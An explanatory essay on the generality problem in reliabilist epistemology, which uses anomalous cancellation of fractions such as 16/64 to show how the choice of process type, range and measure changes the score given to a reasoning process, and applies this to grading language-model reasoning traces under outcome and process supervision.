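# How to individuate and score the reasoning process behind a model's answer

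## How can one correct answer come from many reasoning processes?

To individuate a reasoning process is to say which process it is, and so which other cases count as the same process. This isn't necessary for marking only an answer, but anyone who marks the reasoning behind it has to say what procedure led to the answer, how often that procedure gives right answers, and over which cases to count. Philosophers have discussed this difficulty since the 1970s in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, mostly under the name "generality problem". Developers of AI models face it whenever they train or grade a model on how it reasons.

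Three pupils can reach the correct answer 16/64 = 1/4 by different processes. One divides both numbers by 16. Another remembers the result from an earlier lesson. A third strikes out the 6 above the line and the 6 below it, then reads off 1/4. Mathematicians call this third method anomalous cancellation. In a foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger passes on the story of a student who "simplified" 16/64 this way.

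How good is striking as a procedure? Take all fractions smaller than 1 that have the form (10a + b)/(10b + c), where a, b and c are digits from 1 to 9. These are the two-digit fractions whose numerator ends in the digit with which the denominator begins. There are 360 of them: 324 in which a is smaller than b, and 36 in which a equals b and c is larger than both. Striking out the shared digit b leaves a/c. The value stays the same only if

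(10a + b) × c = a × (10b + c),

which rearranges to

10a(b − c) = c(b − a).

If a equals b, the right side is zero, so c must equal b and the fraction is 1, which is not in the set. So a is smaller than b, both sides are positive, and c(b − a) is a multiple of 10. Since c and b − a are single digits, one of them has to be 5 and the other even. If c = 5, the equation becomes b = 9a/(2a − 1), which is a digit greater than a only when a is 1 or 2, giving 19/95 and 26/65. If b − a = 5, it becomes c = 2a(a + 5)/(2a + 1), which is a digit only when a is 1 or 4, giving 16/64 and 49/98. MathWorld's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists only these four fractions.

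Striking is therefore right in 4 of 360 cases, or 1.1%. Dividing both numbers by their greatest common factor is right in all 360, including those where the factor is 1 and the fraction stays as it is. Recall is right for the fractions the pupil has learned correctly and gives no answer for the rest. All three pupils write 1/4 for 16/64, so their answers don't show which pupil used which method.

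### Process reliabilism

The pupil who reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes has a true belief but no good reason to be confident in it. Epistemologists say that such a belief lacks justification, though they disagree about what justification requires. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, first considers principles that depend only on the belief itself. One of them counts a belief as justified if holding it guarantees that it is true. Any belief in a mathematical truth meets this condition, because a mathematical truth could not have been false. But Goldman describes a character, Nelson, who comes to believe a very complex mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning. Nelson's belief is unjustified even though it cannot be wrong, and the same is true of the pupil's belief that 16/64 equals 1/4.

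Goldman argues that these principles fail because they ignore what caused the belief. He notes that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization give unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning normally give justified ones. The obvious difference between the two groups is how often they produce false beliefs. He therefore proposes that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, a view philosophers now call process reliabilism. As a first approximation, he defines reliability as "the tendency of a process to produce beliefs that are true rather than false".

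Both reliability and justification come in degrees. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who caught a glimpse of it in the distance, and hasty looks at distant things do mislead people more often. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. For processes that start from other beliefs, Goldman requires conditional reliability, meaning that a sufficient share of the conclusions must be true when the premises are true, because even sound reasoning can't be expected to reach the truth from false premises. A pupil who misreads 64 as 84 and then divides correctly gets the wrong fraction because of the misreading, not the reasoning.

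Many philosophers reject the theory. Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the person who has it, typically as a reason the person could give, whereas Goldman allows justified beliefs for which the believer can give no reason. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) sides with the internalists. It argues that human knowledge accumulates through explicit arguments and correct rules of reasoning, which reliability alone leaves out, and that a belief's cause is distinct from its justification.

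The best-known counterexample to the view that a reliable process is enough to justify a belief comes from Laurence BonJour, and *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) discusses it at length. Norman has a clairvoyant power that is never wrong, but he has no evidence that he has it. One morning he has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it. BonJour finds this belief irrational despite the reliable process behind it. Beddor is inclined to answer that an adult with such a power would have noticed some sign of it by now, so the absence of signs counts against the hunch. This answer relies on evidence, which simple reliabilism does not mention, and Beddor hopes for a theory that combines reliability and evidence.

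A grader can leave open whether reliability amounts to justification. Someone who denies this may still want to know how often a procedure gets things right, and must then say which procedure they mean. Internalists who mark explicit arguments face a similar problem when they ask whether a pupil's argument was the one that led the pupil to the answer.

### Tokens, types and the generality problem

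A process token is the particular chain of events that produced one answer on one occasion, such as one pupil's reading, noticing and crossing out on a Tuesday morning. A process type is a repeatable kind of process to which a token belongs, such as striking out a shared digit. Only types have a success rate. Goldman's example is a type that produces truth 80% of the time, which a single event cannot do. The pupil's token happened once and led to 1/4, so there is no ratio to compute. When people call a particular piece of reasoning reliable, they mean that some type it belongs to is reliable.

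Goldman himself moved from token to type. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, his earlier theories of knowledge focused on the specific cause of a belief, while process reliabilism focuses on how the general process performs elsewhere. This change lets the theory explain what is wrong with a lucky answer, but it also creates the theory's most discussed difficulty, because every token belongs to many types.

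Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the standard illustration. Smith has good eyesight and knows the common trees. On a sunny afternoon she looks out of a window, sees a maple close by, and believes that there is a maple near the house. Her belief is justified, but whether it counts as justified under process reliabilism depends on how we classify the process that produced it. She formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She also judged from a characteristically maple-like appearance that a maple was near, which is much more reliable. And because she was looking through a window pane, she also identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable because most solid obstructions are not made of glass. The generality problem is to say which type of process is the one whose reliability is supposed to determine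 whether the belief is justified. Conee and Feldman call this the relevant type.

We can quantify the same problem with fractions. The pupil who struck out the sixes in 16/64 produced one token. Each row below describes a type that token belongs to and gives the type's score on those of the 360 fractions that the description applies to.

| Process type | Fractions it applies to | Correct results | Reliability |
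|---|---|---|---|
| Striking out a shared digit | 360 | 4 | 1.1% |
| Striking out a shared 6 | 48 | 2 | 4.2% |
| Striking out a shared 6 when the numerator is 16 | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
| Striking out the sixes in 16/64 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All four descriptions are accurate. Most people will feel that the top row is the fair one, but a broader description, "simplifying a fraction on paper", also fits what the pupil did and includes everyone who divides properly. Goldman saw the problem with very narrow types, like the one at the bottom of the table. A type with only one instance is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, so its score only shows whether the answer was right. He said that people ordinarily group processes into broad types, but admitted that he could not give the principle behind this.

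One of Conee and Feldman's three requirements for a solution is that it be principled, which rules out choosing a type case by case until the verdicts look right. They compare this with the claim that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, which has no content if someone explains suitability only by pointing at the winner after each race. A teacher who scored a favourite pupil by the bottom row of the table and everyone else by the top row would also be choosing the type to fit the verdict.

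A solution must also give defensible verdicts. "Always use the narrowest type" is a general rule, but it counts any method that happens to get 16/64 right as reliable. Conee and Feldman give a sharper example against very narrow types. Smith recognises an elm by the tiny notches along the edge of a leaf. Jones counts the notches on the same leaf, divides by six, which he calls his "tree number", and gets nine, which he has decided is the magic number for elms. Suppose that only elms look like this. Then a type that covers only processes starting from exactly this look and ending in the belief "elm" is reliable for both Smith and Jones. It ignores the superstition in the middle of Jones's process, which a theory about processes should register.

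Finally, a solution must keep to the reliabilist idea that how a process works, described in neutral terms, determines whether the resulting belief is justified. Sorting all processes into "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence" would break this requirement even if the results were sensible, because calling evidence "adequate" already judges the belief without measuring reliability. Sorting arithmetic processes into just two types, simplifying by a valid method and simplifying by an invalid one, has the same flaw, because the grader must judge the method before counting how often it gives correct answers.

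Conee and Feldman thought the prospects for meeting all three requirements were "worse than bleak", though reliabilists have since proposed rules that draw on psychology and on how people ordinarily describe thinking. The requirements are worth keeping even for people who aren't reliabilists. A scheme for marking reasoning is unprincipled if its designers choose the descriptions after seeing the answers, and it can't give an independent score if they build "good reasoning" into its categories.

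### Type, range and measure

Even if everyone agrees to score the pupil under "striking out shared digits", the success rate depends on which fractions are used. Over the 360 above it is 1.1%. ProofWiki's *Anomalous Cancellation on 2-Digit Numbers/Examples* gives an infinite family, beginning 16/64, 166/664, 1666/6664, for which the procedure is always right, because every member equals 1/4 and striking out the sixes leaves 1/4. In base 7, or any other prime base, the procedure is never right for two-digit fractions below 1. If a prime p replaces 10 in the equation from the derivation, p has to divide the product of two positive numbers smaller than itself, which is impossible. Dividing by a common factor works in every base and at every length, whereas the success of striking out digits depends on both, and *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation* (2023) studies this dependence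 in general.

The range of evaluation is the set of cases over which one measures reliability. Conee and Feldman treat choosing this range as separate from choosing the process type, and note that the generality problem arises whichever range one chooses. They use William Alston's formula, which counts a type as reliable if a large share of its results would be true across many different situations like those people ordinarily meet. Goldman deliberately left it vague whether to count only what happens in the long run or also what would happen in realistic situations that never occur.

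Whether a process counts as reliable can depend on the range of environments in which it is evaluated. Goldman discusses a world in which a benevolent demon makes most wishes come true, so wishful thinking is reliable there. He was unsure whether it would also justify beliefs there. He considers accepting that it would, counting only environments that nobody has manipulated, and judging wishful thinking by how it performs in the actual world. These replies evaluate the same process over different ranges of environments. The choice of time period can matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008, revised 2021) reports Matthew Frise's example of weather forecasts. Because forecasts have improved, the type "believing the forecast" has a better record now than it had twenty years ago, and an evaluator has to say which years to include.

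A process's score also depends on the measure used. Process reliabilists usually score a process by the share of the beliefs it produces that are true. A pupil who has correctly memorised ten of the 360 fractions, and stays silent on the others, has a perfectly reliable process on that measure. The same pupil scores 2.8% if one counts correct answers per question asked. One could also weigh mistakes by their size, which a plain count of errors ignores. Striking the nines out of 19/94 gives 1/4 where the true value is about 0.20, while striking the sixes out of 56/61 gives 5 for a number smaller than 1.

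Goldman expected no exact threshold for the share of true beliefs a process must produce to count as reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia puts it well above one half but short of certainty. Jarrett Leplin, also discussed there, drops the ratio and calls a process reliable if it would never produce a false belief under normal conditions. A procedure that gets 95% of its answers right could therefore be reliable by the ratio but not by Leplin's definition.

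These choices interact, so a percentage alone can be misleading. A tired pupil who divides by common factors and slips once in twenty fractions scores 95% over the 360. A pupil who strikes out sixes scores 100% over the family that begins with 16/64. Ranking the two by score would put the worse procedure first. The comparison is fair only if both pupils face the same fractions and the marker counts errors the same way for both.

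### The same questions for a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, often billions. Training adjusts these numbers using an enormous body of text, so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. To answer a question, the program feeds the question into the network, which computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The program picks one piece, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. (Engineers call these pieces "tokens", but they are unrelated to process tokens.) The choice of each piece is usually partly random, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers, or the same answer through different text.

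Many models write out their working before or with their answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It can affect the answer because the text a model has already written becomes part of the input for what it writes next, so a sum in the third line is available when the model reaches the tenth. But this doesn't guarantee that the trace describes the computation that led to the answer. A network that has learned to continue text can write "divide both numbers by 16" because such sentences often come before "1/4".

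Developers train models further by rewarding some outputs over others, which makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. Outcome supervision trains or grades a model on its final answer alone, while process supervision uses the steps that lead to the answer. A step is a segment of the trace that the grader scores as one unit. If a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes, outcome supervision gives the trace full marks because the answer is correct. Process supervision can mark it down, provided the grader recognises the step as bad.

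Marking answers can detect bad procedures. A model that always strikes gets 356 of the 360 fractions wrong. But a model that strikes in the four cases where striking works and divides in all the others gets every answer right, so marking answers on these fractions cannot distinguish it from a model that always divides. This difference arguably doesn't matter if the model will only ever be given these 360 fractions. With longer fractions, the two procedures may give different answers, and how the mixed model behaves there depends on what made it strike in the four cases.

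This way of scoring doesn't require a model to have beliefs, because a success rate can be calculated from whether its outputs are correct. *Grounds for trust* (2019) had already applied Goldman's theory to computer simulations under the name "computational reliabilism", leaving its formulation largely unchanged. The harder part of applying the theory to a model is identifying the process, and we can look for it in three places.

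The reasoning process behind an answer can be described at the level of the whole system, the internal computation, or the written trace. The system is the model together with its instructions, any tools it can call, such as a calculator, and the rule by which it chooses among several attempts. The internal computation is the numbers that the network works out between input and output. Suppose that a system simplifies 16/64 to 1/4, and that the trace contains the sentence "both numbers divide by 16". The developer's records might show that the system also sent the fraction to a calculator. A researcher who examined the network might find that 1/4 was already the most probable answer before the model had written a word, as one would expect from recall. All of this could be true of a single process token. But the calculator also works for fractions with six digits, recall fails for fractions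 that were not in the training text, and the rule in the trace, dividing both numbers by a common factor, is valid for every fraction, whether or not the model followed it.

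## Can a rule pick out the process that counts?

Reliabilists have proposed several rules for choosing the relevant type. The pupil who struck out the sixes in 16/64 is a good test case because most people already know roughly what score they want. Striking out digits this way gives the right answer for 1.1% of the 360 fractions, so a rule that scores this pupil at about 1% looks sensible, and one that gives a score of 100% is wrong.

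### Everyday types, scientific types and context

Goldman's examples of processes, such as wishful thinking and hasty generalization, come from everyday language, and Conee and Feldman grant that these examples give the theory its initial appeal. But one token process fits many everyday categories, which differ in reliability. The pupil was doing arithmetic, simplifying a fraction, taking a shortcut and working indoors. One category can also cover both justified and unjustified beliefs. A hasty glance into the yard is enough to justify a belief that there is a tree there, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has.

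A rule could instead pick out the process by the person's habits. An expert naturalist and a novice follow different routines when they look at the same tree, and the expert's belief is better justified. Conee and Feldman reply that people often exercise several habits at once, and that some justified beliefs come from no habit at all, as when Smith happens to notice a cardinal in her maple. The same habit can also produce both justified and unjustified beliefs. Someone who always judges the theme of a philosophy article from its last paragraph is justified only when that paragraph presents the theme clearly.

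Alston looks to science and proposes that each process token has something like a natural kind, a category as fundamental to it as being human is to a person. Conee and Feldman object that several sciences classify the same token, for instance as an electrochemical process, an organic process and a visual process. Alston then limits the choice to psychology, and within psychology to the function actually at work, which maps features of the input to the resulting belief. Conee and Feldman reply with the example of a pot of water boiling at sea level. This event is a case of bringing water to a boil at that pressure, bringing water to a boil, and bringing a liquid to a boil, and all three are physically real. In the same way, the pupil's single act of striking out the sixes shows a disposition to turn 16/64 into 1/4, to strike out sixes, and to strike out any matching digit.

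One rule assigns each token process a single type by always choosing the most specific causal type. Two tokens belong to the same type only if they share every feature that contributed causally, from the input to the belief. Conee and Feldman build this rule from suggestions by Alston and Goldman. The rule is useless for arithmetic, however. Identical causes normally lead to the same belief, so the type for the pupil who strikes out the 6s contains only processes that end in the belief that 16/64 equals 1/4. That belief is always true, so the type is perfectly reliable. A careful pupil who slips once and writes 1/3 gets a perfectly unreliable type, because 16/64 never equals 1/3.

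Conee and Feldman doubt that the best psychological explanation of a belief picks out the right type of process. There may be no single best explanation, since a narrow one serves some purposes and a broad one others, and good explanations may not pick out types that are useful for judging beliefs. Ralph Baergen had suggested that rough classifications come from a more reliable process than fine ones, drawing on a theory of vision in which people first classify an object roughly and then more finely. But a person with good training in elms and a shaky grasp of deciduous trees in general can be better justified in believing that a tree is an elm than that it is deciduous.

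Mark Heller gave up the search for a fixed rule and held that the relevant type varies with the context in which people talk about the belief. Conee and Feldman, in a reply quoted in Olsson (2016), *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, concede that this sometimes works. If someone lists three ways to start an old car (rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, and praying before turning the key), then jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which type they mean. Usually, though, nobody has given a list, and a list settles the matter only for those who accept it. A teacher who has contrasted striking out digits with dividing will score the pupil at 1.1%, while one who has contrasted striking out sixes with striking out nines will score the same pupil at 4.2%.

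### Typing a process by its evidence

In 2006, Juan Comesaña proposed a rule that picks out the relevant type of process by what the belief is based on. If a person believes p on the basis of evidence e, the relevant type is "believing p on the basis of e". The rule gives a definite type for every belief that rests on evidence, as long as one can say what the evidence was. Comesaña argues that other theories of justification also need an account of what it is to base a belief on something, because a person with excellent evidence may still believe for a bad reason.

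The rule sorts the two pupils' reasoning about the fraction into different types. The pupil who strikes out the sixes has as evidence that 1/4 remains, while the pupil who divides relies on 16 going into 16 once and into 64 four times. But both types have the same conclusion, and because that conclusion is a mathematical truth, both score 100%.

In *Algorithm and Parameters*, the philosopher Jack Lyons objects more generally that Comesaña's rule ignores how the mind gets from e to p. He regards the rule as a form of indicator reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if its ground is a good sign that it is true. He contrasts this with process reliabilism using a well-known case, in which Henry looks at a real barn in a region full of convincing barn fronts with nothing behind them. Looking like a barn is a poor sign of being one in that region, yet most philosophers judge Henry's belief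 to be justified, though not knowledge. Process reliabilism can agree, because Henry's visual process also recognises silos, tractors and probably much else, so a few miles of fake barns hardly affect its overall success rate. Lyons claims only an initial advantage for process reliabilism, since an indicator reliabilist might find a reply.

One could repair Comesaña's rule by counting similar conclusions drawn from similar evidence, so that striking the sixes out of 26/65 and 56/61 also affects the pupil's score. But this brings back the generality problem, because someone then has to say which conclusions and evidence are similar enough.

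### Beebe's statistical rule and its collapse

James Beebe's rule of 2004 promises to find the right level of detail by calculation. It has two stages, which Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, set out before they criticise it. In the first stage, a type is a candidate only if all its tokens

- solve the same type of information-processing problem as the token in question,
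- use the same procedure, or algorithm, to solve it, and
- occur in systems with the same cognitive architecture, meaning the same complete set of fundamental cognitive capacities.

These conditions separate striking from dividing, but they allow silly refinements. If every case of striking out a shared digit satisfies them, then so does every case of striking out a shared digit on a Wednesday. The second stage is meant to remove such refinements. A feature F is statistically relevant to a type T if it changes the probability of a true result:

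P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T).

A type is homogeneous if no feature that divides it is statistically relevant, so that all its subtypes are equally reliable. Beebe takes the relevant type to be the broadest homogeneous candidate that contains the token. When someone recognises a tree, for example, the type includes good light because it makes a correct answer more likely, but leaves out the day of the week, which presumably makes no difference.

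Suppose the pupil strikes once in each of the 360 fractions. The overall reliability is 1.1%. Among the fractions that share a 6 it is 4.2%, so the full set is not homogeneous. Among those that also have 16 on top it is 11.1%, so the set that shares a 6 is not homogeneous either. We can stop dividing only when all the remaining cases have the same result. The broadest such set containing 16/64 consists of the four fractions for which striking works, and its reliability is 100%. When the same pupil strikes the sixes out of 56/61 and gets 5, the broadest homogeneous set consists of the other 356 fractions, and its reliability is 0%. Beebe's rule therefore scores every right answer 100% and every wrong answer 0%, which a marker could do without any theory of processes.

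Dutant and Olsson prove that this happens in general. Any type T that has produced both true and false beliefs can be split into T+, the tokens that produced true beliefs, and T−, the tokens that produced false ones. Both satisfy the first-stage conditions if T does, because their tokens still use the same algorithm on the same problem. T+ has a reliability of 1, T− has a reliability of 0, and T lies somewhere between, so T is not homogeneous. The rule therefore either selects no type or selects one whose reliability is 1 for a true belief and 0 for a false one. Good methods have the same problem. If a tired pupil divides by common factors and slips in 18 of the 360 cases, the 342 right answers belong to a type with a reliability of 1 and the 18 slips to a type with a reliability of 0, so the rule never gives the informative figure of 95%.

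Two repairs that make the test less sensitive do not stop types from splitting. The first is to count a feature only if it moves a type across the line between reliable and unreliable. With the line at 90%, the tired pupil's type is above it, but the subtype that contains only slips is below it, so the type still splits. The second is to ignore small differences, say of less than 10 percentage points. But every mixed type has one subtype at 100% and another at 0%, and at least one of these is 50 points or more from the rate for the whole type, so mixed types still split.

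Another repair restores a condition from Wesley Salmon's work on probability, which Beebe had used only in part. Salmon allowed only divisions that can be made without referring to the outcome. One may sort draws from an urn by whether the previous ball was red, but not by whether the ball drawn is red. This condition rules out T+ and T−. Dutant and Olsson reply with a version of Smith who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. She is often right close to maples, and "close to maples" doesn't mention whether her belief is true, but standing there doesn't improve her method. Salmon's condition doesn't help with the fractions either. One can list the four lucky fractions by their digits without mentioning that striking works for them, and the score is 100% again. Dutant and Olsson think the rule measures how likely this particular belief was to be true in its circumstances, which can be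 high even when the method is bad.

They also show that there may be no unique broadest type. Suppose a pupil divides wrongly only when both tired and rushed, the four combinations are equally common, and we may define types using only these two features. Dividing while rested always succeeds, and so does dividing without hurry. Neither type includes the other, so dividing while rested and unhurried belongs to two broadest homogeneous types. This seems a smaller problem than the collapse, because the two types must have the same score. Dividing while rested and unhurried is a subtype of both, and homogeneity requires it to be as reliable as each of them. Dutant and Olsson note that a set of types with the same verdict would logically be enough.

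The repair they find most promising limits the types to natural kinds, since "processes of this sort that happened to give true beliefs" is unlikely to appear in any scientific law. But they see no good way to choose between different sciences' classifications or to merge them, and they conclude that reliabilists should look elsewhere.

### Do people agree on the type anyway?

By then Olsson had already turned to how people ordinarily classify processes. In *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (2011), he argued that part of the dispute is empirical and would take experiments to settle. He reads Conee and Feldman as predicting that people will agree on whether someone's belief is justified but not on whether the process behind it was reliable, unless they are told which type of process to consider. If that prediction is right, the reliabilist's concept of justification can't be the ordinary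 one.

Olsson later proposed a test in which two groups watch about twenty everyday episodes, perhaps on film, such as Wilma looking at a tree in broad daylight. One group says whether each person's belief is justified, and the other says whether the person acquired it reliably. Neither group gets a hint about how to describe the process. Olsson expected the two sets of answers to match. He reports that his colleague Martin Jönsson ran similar experiments with everyday scenarios, controlling for the order of the examples. Jönsson found significant agreement about types, reaching 100% for some examples, and a strong correlation between how reliable people thought a process was and how justified they thought the belief was.

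Olsson explains such agreement using research by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues. People shown a kitchen chair tend to call it a chair, rather than furniture or a kitchen chair. "Furniture" gives almost no information about the object, "chair" implies that it has a seat and that you can sit on it, and "kitchen chair" adds little. People choose a middle level that is informative without being too detailed. Olsson expects them to describe Wilma as seeing a tree for the same reason, rather than as perceiving something or seeing a tree clearly in sunlight.

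Olsson also gives a rule for when only reliability matters. One starts with the most specific category under consideration that contains the token and checks whether that category is reliable. One then moves up to the broadest category that contains the token and matches the first in being reliable or unreliable. The rule answers an objection from Goldman, who pointed out that seeing is generally reliable, seeing a partly hidden person is not, and seeing someone whose face is in plain view while a bush hides their legs is reliable again. Under Olsson's rule, the last case counts simply as seeing.

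For 16/64, the result depends on which categories are considered. Suppose they are "simplifying a fraction", which most people do reliably, and "striking out a shared digit", which is unreliable. The pupil's type is then "striking out a shared digit", which is the correct result. Now suppose someone adds "striking out the sixes in 16/64", which always works. The most specific category is now reliable, so the pupil's type becomes the broadest reliable category, "simplifying a fraction", which is also the type for everyone who divides properly. Olsson thinks people would soon stop adding finer categories in practice. Lyons objects that the rule doesn't require them to stop, and that with the narrowest possible category every true belief would count as justified.

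People could agree perfectly on a description and still be wrong because they all overlook the same thing, for example if the film shows the pupil writing 1/4 but not the crossing out. Olsson accepts that describing how people classify processes is not a method for finding the correct type. He replies that other theories of justification lack such a method too, and Michael Bishop goes further, arguing that the generality problem is everybody's problem. Lyons, unlike Olsson, wants to know which process determines whether a belief is justified, whatever people would say about it.

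### Lyons's algorithm and parameters

Lyons starts from a distinction used in cognitive psychology between a function, which maps inputs to outputs, and an algorithm, which is a step-by-step way of computing a function. Multiplication is one function, and Lyons describes three algorithms for it. You can look up the product of m and n in a large table. You can start at zero and add m to the total n times. Or you can use the method children learn at school, multiplying digit by digit, shifting each row one place to the left and adding the rows. The school method uses a small table for single digits, so a full description also has to include how that table works, and so on down to operations that the hardware, in this case the brain, carries out directly.

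Psychologists who ask whether two tasks use the same process are usually asking about algorithms. They widely agree, for example, that people can read a word aloud either by finding the whole word in memory or by converting its letters into sounds, but nobody thinks that recognising ukuleles and recognising candles require different visual processes. Lyons therefore first sorts processes as psychologists do. Two process tokens belong to the same psychological process type if and only if their complete algorithmic descriptions are the same.

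The algorithm alone is still too broad a category for judging beliefs, because a drunk person may reason by the same algorithm as a sober one and make more mistakes. Lyons adds parameters, which are general psychological variables that systematically affect processing, such as attention, mood, the number of distractions and the match between an object and a stored template. A parameter can change an algorithm's reliability by changing its inputs, as dim light does for vision, or by adding noise, as alcohol does. But it need not affect reliability. For example, when someone multiplies by repeated addition, larger numbers take longer, so size is a parameter for that algorithm even if the answers are always right. With the school method, the time depends on the number of digits instead.

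The full rule is that two tokens belong to the same relevant type if and only if they have the same complete algorithmic description and the same parameter values. If several processes contributed to a belief, the relevant type includes the algorithms and parameters of all of them.

Unlike Beebe's rule, Lyons's does not shrink to a single case, because it limits what can count as a separate algorithm or a parameter. Recognising dogs and recognising cats are separate algorithms only if damage could remove one ability without the other. A variable is a parameter only if a psychological law describes its effect on the algorithm. Presumably there are laws about attention but none about Tuesdays or about cows in Cambridge. The truth of a belief isn't a parameter either, because it has no influence on the processing that led to the belief, so the proof against Beebe does not carry over to Lyons.

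Lyons's most useful example for marking is someone who multiplies by adding, and so works out 2 × 2 as 2 + 2 and gets 4. He says the belief is unjustified because the algorithm that produced it is a bad one, and its success with these inputs doesn't make it a different algorithm. Adding gives the right product only if m + n = mn, which rearranges to (m − 1)(n − 1) = 1. For positive whole numbers, this holds only when both are 2. The algorithm is therefore right for only one of the 81 ordered pairs of digits from 1 to 9, or 1.2%.

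The pupil with 16/64 is in nearly the same position. If the pupil treats all shared digits alike, Lyons's rule sorts the competing descriptions as follows.

| Description of what the pupil did | Place in Lyons's scheme |
|---|---|
| Simplifying a fraction | A task, which different algorithms can carry out |
| Striking out a shared digit | An algorithm |
| Striking out a shared 6 | The same algorithm, since the 6 is only content |
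| Striking out a shared digit while distracted | The same algorithm with a particular parameter value |
| Striking out a shared digit on a Tuesday | The same algorithm, with no further parameter |

The score over the 360 fractions is therefore 1.1%. The proviso matters because a pupil who knows the four curious fractions and strikes digits only in those is using a longer algorithm, which first checks whether the fraction is on the list. This pupil makes the same marks on 16/64, but the process is of a different type and never gives a wrong result.

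Lyons's rule also has consequences that he did not want at first. Suppose someone spends a few tenths of a second trying to imagine a case in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion false, and accepts the argument if nothing comes to mind. They will accept many valid arguments, and now and then an invalid one, such as "if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained". The logical form of the argument makes no difference to the procedure, so it can't be a parameter, and the good and bad inferences belong to the same type. Lyons concludes that they are equally justified, and compares the bad one to a justified belief that happens to be false. A marker who deducts points for every invalid step is applying a standard other than the reliability of the process.

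Other reliabilists resist this treatment of content. Someone might identify all birds by one algorithm that works much better for some species than for others. By Lyons's rule, the person's beliefs about all of them can be equally justified, but Lyons reports that Bishop and Klemens Kappel disagree. He answers that in real cases the parameters will usually differ too. For example, the person might know seven distinguishing marks for blue jays and only two for crows.

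Dutant and Olsson raise a harder objection. They criticise Beebe for assuming that each process token solves one problem by one algorithm, because Smith can be identifying a species and finding out whether there are maples nearby at the same time. Lyons can reply that the complete description of the algorithm covers everything she did, but this reply relies on his test for separate mechanisms, which is awkward for recall. If a pupil has stored 16/64 = 1/4 and 26/65 = 2/5 as separate facts, damage might remove one and leave the other, so remembering each fact would arguably be its own algorithm. Recalling a wrongly memorised fraction would then be 0% reliable and recalling a correctly memorised one 100% reliable, much as under Beebe's rule. Lyons treats looking something up in a table as one algorithm, so he presumably needs human memory to be less divisible than a printed table.

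Some parameters also vary continuously, so two tokens may never have exactly the same values. Lyons suggests grouping the values into ranges, provided the ranges are fixed in advance. He adds that a type with only one actual instance can still have a reliability between 0 and 1, just as a coin tossed once and then destroyed may have been fair. Reliability then depends on what would have happened in other cases, and he deliberately leaves open which environments to count.

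The rule requires psychological knowledge that nobody yet has in full, but Lyons says we can often compare two processes without being able to fully describe either. We know that a distracted pupil using the school method is likely to make more mistakes than an attentive one, even though we lack a complete theory of how people do arithmetic.

### Where does a long process begin?

In the examples so far, one short method leads to one answer. Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, points out that a belief is normally the end of several overlapping processes of different lengths. In his analogy, when he reaches a friend's door in New York, he completes a walk from the subway, a trip from the airport and a journey from Michigan. He might be good at walking through Manhattan but bad at getting to airports on time, so asking whether he arrived by a reliable process makes no sense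 until someone says where the process began.

Suppose the pupil who strikes out matching digits has to find half of 16/64. The pupil strikes out the 6s to get 1/4, halves it correctly and writes 1/8. If the process starts at 1/4, it is halving, which is reliable. If it starts at 16/64, it is striking and then halving, which gives the right result for 1.1% of the 360 fractions. Lyons's rule doesn't settle which process counts, because he expressly sets aside how far back a process goes.

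Some cases have an easy answer. Weatherson imagines hearing an astrologer predict that Napoleon will win the 2013 US presidential election, believing it, and deducing that there will be an election in 2013. The deduction is fine, but the belief it produces is not. We can classify the last step as "deducing something from an unreliably formed belief", which is an unreliable type of process. The same answer works for the pupil's halving.

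It does not work for a case philosophers call bootstrapping. Someone has a very accurate thermometer but no evidence that it is accurate. They see that it shows 20 degrees, believe that the temperature is 20 degrees, and conclude that the thermometer is right this time. Reading the display is reliable, trusting this thermometer is reliable, and the conclusion follows from two reliably formed beliefs. But the whole sequence is a way of checking an instrument by looking at it and trusting it, which Hilary Kornblith calls an unreliable process, and Weatherson agrees. The final belief results from both a reliable last step and an unreliable longer process, so it counts as both justified and unjustified.

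Weatherson sees three obstacles for a reliabilist who says that the last step was unreliable after all. Restrictions on what people may deduce from what they know are hard to defend. This restriction would also have to be wide enough to cover conclusions such as "either the thermometer is right or it will snow tomorrow". And the reliabilist would have to reject the most natural description of the step, which is deduction from reliably formed beliefs. Weatherson does not claim that this refutes reliabilism.

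The ordinary generality problem also plays a part here. If the thermometer is right 99% of the time, the conclusion that it is right this time is also true 99% of the time. The long process looks unreliable only if its type includes people who trust bad thermometers. Kornblith and Weatherson think this is the natural way to classify it, but it is still a choice of type.

Long reasoning also makes the process types very narrow. Lyons's rule counts every process that causally contributed to a belief, and he admits that even his uncle's belief in something heard on television involves hearing, understanding language and accepting testimony, each with its own parameters. A pupil's answer to a long exam question may depend on reading the question, remembering two formulas, doing twenty lines of algebra and checking the result against a rough estimate. Hardly anyone will repeat that exact combination,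 while the broader type "working through an exam question" includes almost every way of doing it, good or bad. Lyons would again ask what would have happened in other cases. But the later steps of a long calculation depend on the earlier results, so changing the numbers can lead to different steps. We then have to decide whether the pupil would still have been using the same process.

A marker could score the twenty lines one at a time instead of describing the whole process, since a step such as "expanding a bracket" recurs in many answers. The marker would still have to combine these scores. If each line is right 95% of the time, errors are independent and the pupil never corrects one, all twenty lines are right only 36% of the time.

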